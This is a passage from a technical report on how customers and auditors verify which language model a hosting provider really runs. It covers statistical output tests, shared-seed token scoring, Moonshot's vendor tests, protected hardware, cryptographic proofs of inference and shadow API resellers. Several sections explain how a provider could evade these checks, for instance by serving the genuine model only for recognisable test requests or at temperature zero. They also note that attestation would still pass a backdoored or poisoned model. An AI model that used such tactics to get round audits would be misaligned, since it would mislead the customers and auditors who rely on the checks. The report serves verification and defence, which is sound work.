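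Some checks also intrude very little on customers. A program could compare uploaded files with the hashes of known malware without an employee seeing any weights. A refusal test on catalogue models doesn't expose any customer's secrets. Reading the prompts sent to a private model is much more intrusive and needs a better justification, such as specific evidence of abuse.

Cutting off service is most effective against customers who need thousands of chips, because only a few companies can supply that many. It is least effective against someone running a small open-weight model, who can move the files to another host within hours or run them on a home computer.

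## Can outsiders test whether a provider runs the model it names?

Outsiders can often test whether a provider runs the open-weight model it names by running their own copy and comparing its answers with the provider's. A few hundred words of output can be enough to reveal heavy quantization. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider cheated. The tests are also much less effective if the provider uses a cheaper model only occasionally, or switches back to the right one when it suspects a test.

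### Why a provider's answers differ

A provider that charges for a large model can save money by running a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-weight version. The provider could also quantize the named model, or send requests to a different model when the named one is busy.

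Many differences are accidental. A provider may use an outdated chat template, wrong default settings or buggy software. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its own service that sometimes kept the model from choosing the most likely token. The bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went undetected for weeks, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

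The software used to run a model can change its test scores even when nothing is obviously broken. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on the same type of chip with six programs, at the same precision and with randomness switched off. One small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems under Hugging Face's Transformers library and 61.9% under Ollama. A customer who saw only those two scores could easily conclude that the lower one came from a worse model.

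The last cause is numerical noise. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because the machine rounds away each 4 in turn, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A provider's machine processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes a token, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

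Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured this noise by giving a small Qwen3 model 3,380 test questions with randomness switched off. Sending the same questions in a different order changed the text of 29% of the answers and the grade of 1.72%. In another comparison, the model correctly answered 26 to a word problem. After Rane turned on a feature that should not affect answers, the model added one word partway through its response and ended up with 13.

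Rane also tried storing the model's cache, its working memory of the conversation so far, in 8 bits per number instead of 16. This changed the grades of 3.36% of answers, about twice as many as reordering did. But compared with one of the original runs, 63 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong, so the overall score hardly moved. A customer who checked only the provider's benchmark score would have missed the change.

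Software can remove the noise by always adding numbers in the same order. In Rane's tests, this made the model about 4% slower, and every rerun then matched word for word. If the provider and the tester had identical chips and software set up this way, they could compare the texts directly. Providers use many kinds of chips and software, so outsiders usually need statistics instead.

### Two distributions and two kinds of error

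A language model doesn't have one fixed answer to a prompt. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Cai and colleagues therefore describe a model as a probability distribution over answers. They write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the provider's service gives it. The provider is honest if

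P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for every prompt x that the user might send. An auditor, who could be a customer, sees only samples from P_actual and has to decide whether the equation holds.

An auditor can wrongly accuse an honest provider (a false positive) or clear one that has substituted another model (a false negative). A stricter test produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Because of numerical noise and differences in software, even an honest provider's results almost never match the auditor's reference exactly, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

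Cai and colleagues found that several obvious tests worked poorly. With randomness switched off, they compared answers from various providers with answers from their own copies of two models. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. Asking a model for its name may reveal its family, but seldom its size or precision, and a provider can instruct the model to give a different name. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

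Token probabilities were more informative. Some providers return the probability of each token the model generates, and an auditor can compare these probabilities with those from a local copy of the model. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues reviewed, including Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic, didn't offer them. A provider could also avoid this test by ceasing to return them.

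### Comparing samples of answers

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin needed only the text of the answers. They asked a provider and a trusted copy of the model to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and cut every answer off at 50 tokens. They measured how similar two answers to the same prompt were by counting the positions where both had the same token.

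The test uses three average similarities: among the trusted copy's answers, among the provider's answers, and between the two groups. The distance between the groups is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. For example, if answers within each group share 12 tokens on average and answers across the groups share 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the provider were running the same model, the third average would also be about 12 and the distance about zero.

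To find out whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, perhaps a thousand times, and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same.

In simulations, the test detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made.) It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 were harder to tell apart, and the test detected that switch 75% of the time when it compared the texts letter by letter.

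In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular provider's version of one of four Llama models. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had served Meta's weights, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged only one or two by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a completely different language model would have.

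The audit doesn't show that any provider was cheating, since a software bug could have the same effect. But each test cost less than a dollar, so any customer could afford to run one and ask the provider to explain the result.

Cai and colleagues found the method less reliable. It caught 8-bit quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better with larger models until the researchers mixed in answers from the original model. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one.

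### Ranking answers against a local copy

Asking for ten answers to the same prompt is unusual, and a provider could learn to recognize it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues say the auditor typically generates 100 more answers with a local copy of the model.

The local copy assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the auditor can see where the provider's token ranks. The lower the rank, the more surprising the token. The auditor scores all 101 answers this way and notes the provider's position among them. If both models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land in any position, so over many prompts about a tenth of its answers should be among the ten most surprising. If a third of them are, the provider is probably running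 something else.

The test detected various substitutions better than existing methods, but it couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantization. Its designers also hadn't tried it against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Such a provider could use the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to expose a substitution.

### Sharing the random seed

Both of these tests have to allow for the randomness in a model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), removes most of that randomness. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, and anyone who starts the formula with the same number, called the seed, gets the same sequence. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, they should get almost the same tokens.

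Many providers' software picks a token in three steps. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For each logit, the software draws a random number, multiplies it by the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), and adds the result to the logit. It then picks the token with the highest total.

The auditor repeats these steps on a trusted copy and compares the token it would have chosen, v, with the token the provider returned, c:

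DiFR score = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c])

Here ℓ is a token's logit, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The table shows an invented example with only three possible tokens and T = 1.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | DiFR score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| fox | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

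The auditor's copy would choose "dog". If the provider also returned "dog", the score is zero. Noise can reverse a near tie, so an honest provider will sometimes return a token with a small positive score, but it should very rarely return "fox". The auditor caps the largest scores so that one extreme score can't dominate, then averages the scores over many tokens. It sets the cutoff for suspicion using the average scores of setups it already accepts as honest.

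The auditor feeds the provider's whole answer through the model at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating a new one. It scores each token given the provider's own earlier tokens, so one token changed by noise doesn't make everything after it look wrong.

### How well DiFR works

When the provider and auditor use the same seed, over 98% of their tokens generally match. Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with about eight billion weights, and about 99% of tokens matched on every honest setup. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate fell to 97% on one older type of chip and 95% with different software. When the researchers quantized the models to 4 bits per weight, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched, so an auditor needs many tokens to tell a bad setup from an honest one.

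AUC ("area under the curve") measures the test's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a bad setup gets a higher score than a randomly chosen batch from an honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
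|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9776 | 0.8317 | 0.5284 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9218 | 0.5561 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9786 | 0.6235 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.7688 |

DiFR could detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. An auditor who wanted to accuse almost no honest providers would need more text. A stricter version of AUC, which counts only cutoffs that wrongly flag less than 1% of honest batches, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1 at 1,000 tokens.

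The small temperature change was much harder to detect. The researchers had counted runs on two types of Nvidia chip as honest, and for this model the differences between the chips hid the effect of the temperature change. On the stricter measure, the test did no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

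A simpler measure, cross-entropy, did detect the temperature change. It is based on how unlikely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the local copy, and it doesn't need a shared seed. But a provider can hide quantization from it by lowering the temperature, which offsets the slight increase in cross-entropy that quantization tends to cause. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of quantized models until the average looked normal, cross-entropy did little better than guessing, but DiFR still detected them. An auditor can calculate both measures from the same text, so it makes sense to use both.

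For ordinary use, DiFR requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to reveal how its software picks tokens. At temperature zero, no seed is needed because the software always picks the token with the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting in November 2025 to test five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, checking about 500,000 tokens from each.

Groq's results were consistent with the nearly full precision it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers found from the answers that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template, which probably explained much of the difference. The test correctly showed that neither was running the researchers' exact setup, but it would have been wrong to accuse them of substituting a cheaper model.

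A dishonest provider could also run the right model only for requests at temperature zero. Few customers use that setting for everyday work, so the provider would keep most of its savings and still pass the test.

### Fingerprints of the model's calculations

A provider could supply more evidence by sending a fingerprint with each answer. As a model processes text, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. TOPLOC, one fingerprinting method, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and their positions. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, compresses all of a layer's activations into a few numbers. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the fingerprints.

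A model's activations contain much more information than its choice of token. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens. In tests with an 8-bit cache, it sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

However, fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write an answer by any method, run the finished text through the genuine model, and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would be pointless for a provider trying to save money, since it would still have to run the genuine model. That argument is convincing if the provider writes its answers with a slightly quantized model. But checking a finished text is several times faster than writing it, so a provider that used a very small model might still save money. The researchers recommend combining fingerprints with the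 token test.

Customers can't use this method without the provider's help, because the provider has to modify its software to produce fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test DiFR on speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a large model by having a small one draft its tokens. They propose a way to check outputs produced this way, but the provider would have to record how it accepted or replaced each drafted token.

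### Moonshot's tests of Kimi providers

A model's developer can run tests like these on everyone who sells it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, started doing so in 2025 after users complained that Kimi K2 worked badly at some providers. Most of the complaints were about tool calls, in which a model sends a request to another program, for example to search the web. The request has to follow a fixed format, called a schema, or the program can't read it.

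Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and to Moonshot's own service. It first checks whether the provider's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. The similarity score, known as F1, is

2 × (cases where both call a tool) ÷ (provider's calls + Moonshot's calls)

It then checks what share of the provider's calls follow the schema. In early results that Karvonen and colleagues cite, some providers had a similarity of only 61% to 72%. The table shows some of the results from November 15, 2025, for two versions of K2. The last two rows cover open-source programs that many providers use to run models.

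| Provider or software | K2 0905: similarity (pass mark 80%) | K2 0905: valid calls | K2 Thinking: similarity (pass mark 73%) | K2 Thinking: valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Passed | 100% | Passed | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Passed | 100% | Passed | 86.9% |
| Together | Passed | 72.0% | Passed | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | Passed | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | Passed | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
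| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
| vLLM | Passed | 76.0% | Passed | 87.2% |
| SGLang | Passed | 73.1% | Passed | 95.5% |

The pass marks look low because Kimi's answers are partly random. When Moonshot tested its own K2 Thinking service against itself, the average similarity was 76%, so NovitaAI's 72.2% was a narrow failure. Chutes had a more obvious problem. Its version of K2 Thinking called tools 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's, which limited its similarity to about 70% at most.

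The results for vLLM and SGLang suggest that the software caused much of the trouble. Even an honest provider running the correct K2 0905 weights on either program could have got invalid tool calls about a quarter of the time. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran K2 on vLLM and at first got far worse results than Moonshot's service.

Moonshot asked providers to update to corrected versions of the software and to use guided encoding, which prevents the model from writing anything that breaks the schema. It also asked them to rename the labels on earlier tool calls before passing a conversation to the model, because K2 expects a particular format and makes mistakes if it sees another. Moonshot's own service had been doing this renaming automatically. A provider that didn't know about this step could therefore have run exactly the published weights and still given worse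 answers than Moonshot.

The published results don't show which providers made which changes. Moonshot also worked with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix the causes in their software. This is probably more effective than contacting every provider, since one fix reaches everyone who updates. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers for the newer Kimi K3 in October 2026.

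Moonshot released the current test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6, which Vals AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists as released on April 20, 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many strange benchmark scores had come from people using the wrong settings, so the test first checks whether a provider enforces the right ones. It then tests image reading, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose quantization and cache errors that short answers hide.

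Moonshot now gives providers early access to new models so that they can find problems before customers do. It has also promised a public leaderboard of providers, although its announcement included benchmark scores only for its own service. The full test takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for a hub, that would cost about $720, which is cheap for a provider but too much for most customers to spend on each provider they try.

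Moonshot has an interest in the outcome because it sells access to the same models and its test uses its own service as the standard. But others can check its work, because it has published the test program and half of the original tool-call requests. EvalScope, a separate evaluation tool, lets anyone send those 2,000 requests to a provider.

A label such as "4-bit" doesn't by itself show whether a provider has changed a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* states that Moonshot releases the model in a 4-bit format. A provider running it at 4 bits is doing what the developer intended, whereas a provider that converted a 16-bit Llama model to 4 bits would be changing it.

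### Models without a public copy

DiFR, activation fingerprints and the ranking test all require a trusted copy of the model. An outsider can run a small Llama model on one rented GPU, but the largest open-weight models require renting a whole server or trusting another provider to supply the reference. Outsiders can't get a copy of closed models such as Claude or GPT.

Gao and colleagues' method can still help with closed models, because it needs only samples of text. A customer could compare Claude on Amazon Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own service, or compare this month's answers with last month's. A difference would show that the two services weren't running the same setup, or that something had changed since last month. But if the developer itself had replaced the model before the customer collected any samples, the customer would have no samples from the original model to compare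 with.

A provider could also give an auditor special access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on the short reasoning summaries that some models show to users. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those tokens more often. Later, the auditor counts these tokens in a summary to check which model wrote it.

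In the researchers' experiments, this method reliably detected switches to a model of another family or size, without the auditor seeing the provider's machines. But it identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could use the named model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Showing which model wrote the answer would take stronger evidence, such as proof from the provider's hardware.

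### Swapping models on some requests

Even a perfect test of one answer says nothing about the answers that nobody tests. Suppose a provider sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model, and a customer checks 50 randomly chosen answers. The probability that all 50 came from the right model is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

so the provider would escape detection about 8% of the time. The customer would need 90 checks to bring this down to 1%. If the provider swapped only 1% of requests, 50 checks would miss every swap about 61% of the time.

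Real checks also raise false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 50 checks of an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so a customer would have to check many more answers before accusing anyone. Short answers are also hard to check, because DiFR needs about 300 tokens to detect even 4-bit quantization. The customer can combine several short answers to get enough tokens, but if only one in twenty came from the cheaper model, the other nineteen would mostly hide it.

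A provider that swaps the model on a random 5% of requests saves less than 5% of its running costs. If it swapped the model on half of them, 50 perfect checks would almost certainly catch it. Random checks therefore limit how much a provider can gain by cheating, if it can't tell which answers a customer will check.

A provider that can recognise tests can send only those requests to the genuine model. It can look for well-known benchmark questions, repeated prompts or a temperature of zero. The best defence is to check answers from ordinary work. A customer could set a seed for every request, save the answers, and check a random sample a week later. The provider couldn't know in advance which answers would be checked. But this works only if the provider lets customers set the seed and tells them how its software picks tokens, and a provider that planned to cheat could refuse.

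## Can a provider prove which model it ran?

A provider can supply two kinds of proof that don't require customers to test its answers. It can run the model on a protected processor, which signs a statement about the software and weights it has loaded. This slows the model only slightly, but customers have to trust the processor's maker. Or the provider can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, which removes the need for that trust but usually takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

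### From loading the weights to a signed report

A protected processor runs a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment. Nvidia has built the feature into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Cai and colleagues set up a small service that used it, in roughly these steps:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on an Intel or AMD processor that protects the machine's memory. A secure channel connects it to the Nvidia chip that will do most of the work.
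2. As the machine starts, the processor measures its software, which means computing a hash of the core of the operating system and the startup instructions. The startup software then verifies the disk that holds the inference program.
3. The inference program loads the weights and confirms that their hash is the right one for the model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of keys, and the processor signs a report of the measurements. This signed report is the attestation.
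5. The user verifies the signature, compares the measurements with the published values, and sends prompts over a connection that only the measured program can decrypt.

Without the keys in step 4, a provider could show customers the report from one honest machine and send their prompts to another.

A measurement is a long number, so users also need to know which program it belongs to. Cai and colleagues therefore want the inference program to be open source, although the weights can stay private. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model from the developer's files, but users of a closed model learn only that its name always refers to the same weights. That would still stop a provider from switching to a cheaper model when demand is high.

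The numerical noise that complicates statistical tests doesn't matter here, because the user compares file hashes rather than the model's answers. A quantized copy has a different hash even if it gives nearly the same answers.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model running on one H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial provider works, protection reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With a single request, the output fell from 117 to 99 tokens a second, or about 15%. The wait for the first token grew by 6 to 11 milliseconds, too little to notice. A model spread over many chips might slow down more, since the data exchanged between chips would have to be protected.

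### What customers still have to trust

The customer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider's word. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, that means trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware (the software built into the chip), and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Song also notes that this protection is tied to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

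Physical security is a more awkward problem, because the company that customers want to check often has the server in its own building. Nvidia puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" outside the scope of the H100's protection, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching equipment to the servers' memory, and the makers replied that they hadn't designed the protection to stop such attacks. A provider that got a signing key this way could sign false reports about machines with no protection. A company that only wants to save money on computing would be taking a lot of trouble and risking being caught in a serious crime, but a government or a criminal group might think it worthwhile.

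Users also have to get the right hash from somewhere other than the provider, as they do with downloaded files.

Developers also have reasons to want attestation. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine whose measurements match the expected ones, so a host could run a developer's model without being able to copy the weights. Anthropic called it "just a sketch" and said it was too soon to say which features might follow. Logs are weaker evidence than attestation because the provider writes them, but noze describes them as the level of proof that companies can show an auditor in practice. Amazon Bedrock's request log is off by default.

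### Hardware that locks out the host

The same protection that lets a customer verify a host can also stop the host from inspecting what the customer runs. In Cai and colleagues' design, the processor prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing its memory. If a customer rents such a machine and loads an abliterated model, the host can't hash the weights, run a refusal test or read the prompts. The host still has its billing records, but they are of little use for detecting a modified copy of an existing model.

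Hospitals and rival AI developers want this secrecy, so hosts will probably sell more of it. But a host could require customers to run an approved program inside the protected area. The program could compare the weights with a list of known malware, or send the model a few hundred harmful requests, and report only whether the model passed. The attestation would prove to the host that the customer was running the approved program, and none of the host's employees would see the weights.

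This rule would work for customers who want an ordinary chatbot service. Customers who write their own software would need an exemption, and anybody with something to hide could ask for one too. Still, without the rule, a host learns only that the customer is running a program with an unfamiliar measurement.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Mathematical proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. They work because checking a calculation can take far less computation than doing it. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Freivalds' algorithm, a well-known method for checking the result of multiplying two tables of numbers. A language model spends most of its time on such multiplications.

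Suppose a provider multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It reports a result with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer now picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to combine the rows of the first table:

1 × (1, 2) + 10 × (3, 4) = (31, 42)

Multiplying this single row by the second table gives (449, 522). Combining the rows of the provider's result in the same way also gives (449, 522), so the result passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, combining the rows would have given (449, 532), and the customer would have known the result was wrong.

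The check saves no work on tables this small, but on tables with 4,096 rows and columns it takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the full calculation. A wrong result could pass by luck, but the chance is tiny if the customer picks numbers from a large enough range.

The provider must not know the random numbers before it commits to a result, or it could arrange its errors to cancel out. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the provider computes a hash of its work and uses a formula to derive the random numbers from that hash, so changing the work also changes the numbers.

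A full proof has to connect all the model's steps and show that the weights are the ones the provider committed to in advance. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, so a company with a closed model could use it.

### From days to minutes

Until recently, proving which model a provider ran took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took about 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At zkLLM's rate, proving 2,000 tokens one by one would take more than 18 days.

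Newer systems wait until the text is finished and process it all at once. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using FlashProve to detect secret substitutions by routing services and tampering by attackers.

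FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). It reaches that rate by working on 24 requests together, so each batch takes nearly four minutes. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for a single request. Before FlashProve, the only existing proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

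The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The table compares these two systems with Merbaum and colleagues' Maverick, which is unrelated to Meta's model of that name.

| System | Largest model tested | Provider's extra computing | Customer's work | Can it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
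| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 72 to 94 times the normal amount | Download 19 MB, compute for about 20 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times | Download about 140 MB, compute for 19 seconds | No |
| Maverick | 400 billion | Almost none | Do part of the model's calculations and check the rest | No |

Sable's proofs would gradually reveal a closed model's weights, after roughly 20,000 of them, so it suits only open-weight models.

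Maverick adds little work for the provider because the customer's computer does more. The provider multiplies the big tables and sends back the results. The customer's computer checks them with a faster version of the method above and does the lighter calculations itself. A laptop without a graphics chip received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from the 400-billion-weight model, about as fast as most people read. However, the researchers used a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes and phones don't have.

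A proof that needs 72 times as much computing as the answer is impractical for every message in a chat. But a provider could promise to prove any answer that a customer picked afterwards. If customers picked 1% of answers, the provider would need about 72% more computing. Unlike statistical tests, these proofs would raise no false alarms about an honest provider, as long as it had served exactly the version of the model that the proof covers.

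### Which version the proof covers

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. To avoid rounding noise, FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a version of the model converted to whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one right result. This conversion, a kind of quantization, changes the model's answers. Solberg found that the whole-number Qwen model's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models, once converted, scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths.

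A customer who paid for the original model gets proof that the provider ran a slightly different, whole-number version. The provider also has to serve that version, or its answers may not match the proof. With 32 users at once, Solberg's software for serving it produced tokens at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

FlashProve and Sable also cover different parts of a reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but more loosely. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would still pass. Sable checks every token, the random sampling and where the reply ends. A customer told that a reply comes "with a proof" would still need to ask which of these the proof covers.

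Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to prove a model's computation as providers run it, including rounding. It checks a random sample of the calculations and accepts small deviations in each. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, would affect nearly all of the calculations. Lowering that limit from one half to one tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far the method is slow even at weaker settings, taking 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

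*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate numbers, then reveals those along a path through the network. The customer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a seven-billion-weight Llama model, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. But the revealed numbers include some of the weights, and someone who checks one path learns little about small changes elsewhere.

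Any of these programs could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The program that checks a provider's proofs matters most to customers, because a bug there could make it accept a false proof. A bug in the program that generates those proofs could reveal a developer's weights.

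### Proving that an evaluation still applies

Both kinds of proof establish which model ran, but not whether that model is safe. A provider could serve one of the poisoned models that Düzgün found, with its hostile chat template, and still give every customer a valid attestation, because the weights, template and software would all match their published hashes. A model with a backdoor trained into its weights would also pass, because the provider would be running the model it named.

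If somebody has already tested a model, proof of identity can show whether the results apply to the model a customer is using. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports considerable interest in this use. Participants wanted auditors and users to be able to tell whether a provider was running the version that outsiders had evaluated or a modified one. The report describes this as feasible with current methods.

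The simplest way to link evaluation scores to a served model is for an evaluator to test the model on protected hardware and publish the hash from the attestation alongside the scores. A customer who later gets an attestation with the same hash knows that the scores belong to those weights. FlashProve's commitment could serve the same purpose if the developer doesn't want to rely on a chip maker.

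South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that the developer of a closed model run it on a test set and produce a zero-knowledge proof of the outputs. Customers can then verify the published score without seeing the weights or repeating the test. The high cost of proofs matters less here because the developer needs to do this only once per model version. At Solberg's price, proving 1,000 test answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. Tests in which an agent works for hours would be much harder to prove, since the longest text Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens.

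A proven score can still mislead. The developer could have trained the model on the test questions, or tried twenty versions and published a proof for the best one. The service may also run the tested weights with instructions that the evaluator never saw. Song's design would include those instructions in the provider's commitment without revealing them. An evaluator could then refuse to publish results for a model unless its commitment included the instructions used for customers.

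## What can be checked when access is resold?

A customer who buys access to a model through a reseller can check very little if the reseller won't say where it sends requests. An audit of three such services found strong signs that some endpoints served one model under another's name. A reseller can also read and change everything that passes through it, and the model's developer can't see who the real customer is.

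### Shadow APIs and why people use them

Some resellers publish where requests go. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, is a documented channel. So is OpenRouter, a router that offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a service that claims to sell access to a developer's official models but doesn't document how it gets that access. Such a service issues its own keys or credits and gets around the developer's regional restrictions.

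Those restrictions create much of the demand for resold access. Users in China, Russia and Iran can't directly access OpenAI's API, and Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to models such as Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Shadow APIs usually accept Alipay or WeChat, which helps customers who can't pay the developer directly.

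Some resale services are also cheaper. One that Zhang and colleagues audited charged nearly 30% less than the official price for OpenAI and Google models. Another charged 9% more for the same models, so its customers presumably wanted access rather than a discount.

### Seventeen services in 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. They identified 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the services' addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

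Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper, so experiments that relied on them can't be repeated on the same endpoints.

The operator of a shadow API may not know what it is selling either. One of the 17 APIs drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its offerings as distilled, degraded or of undisclosed origin.

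### The audit of 24 endpoints

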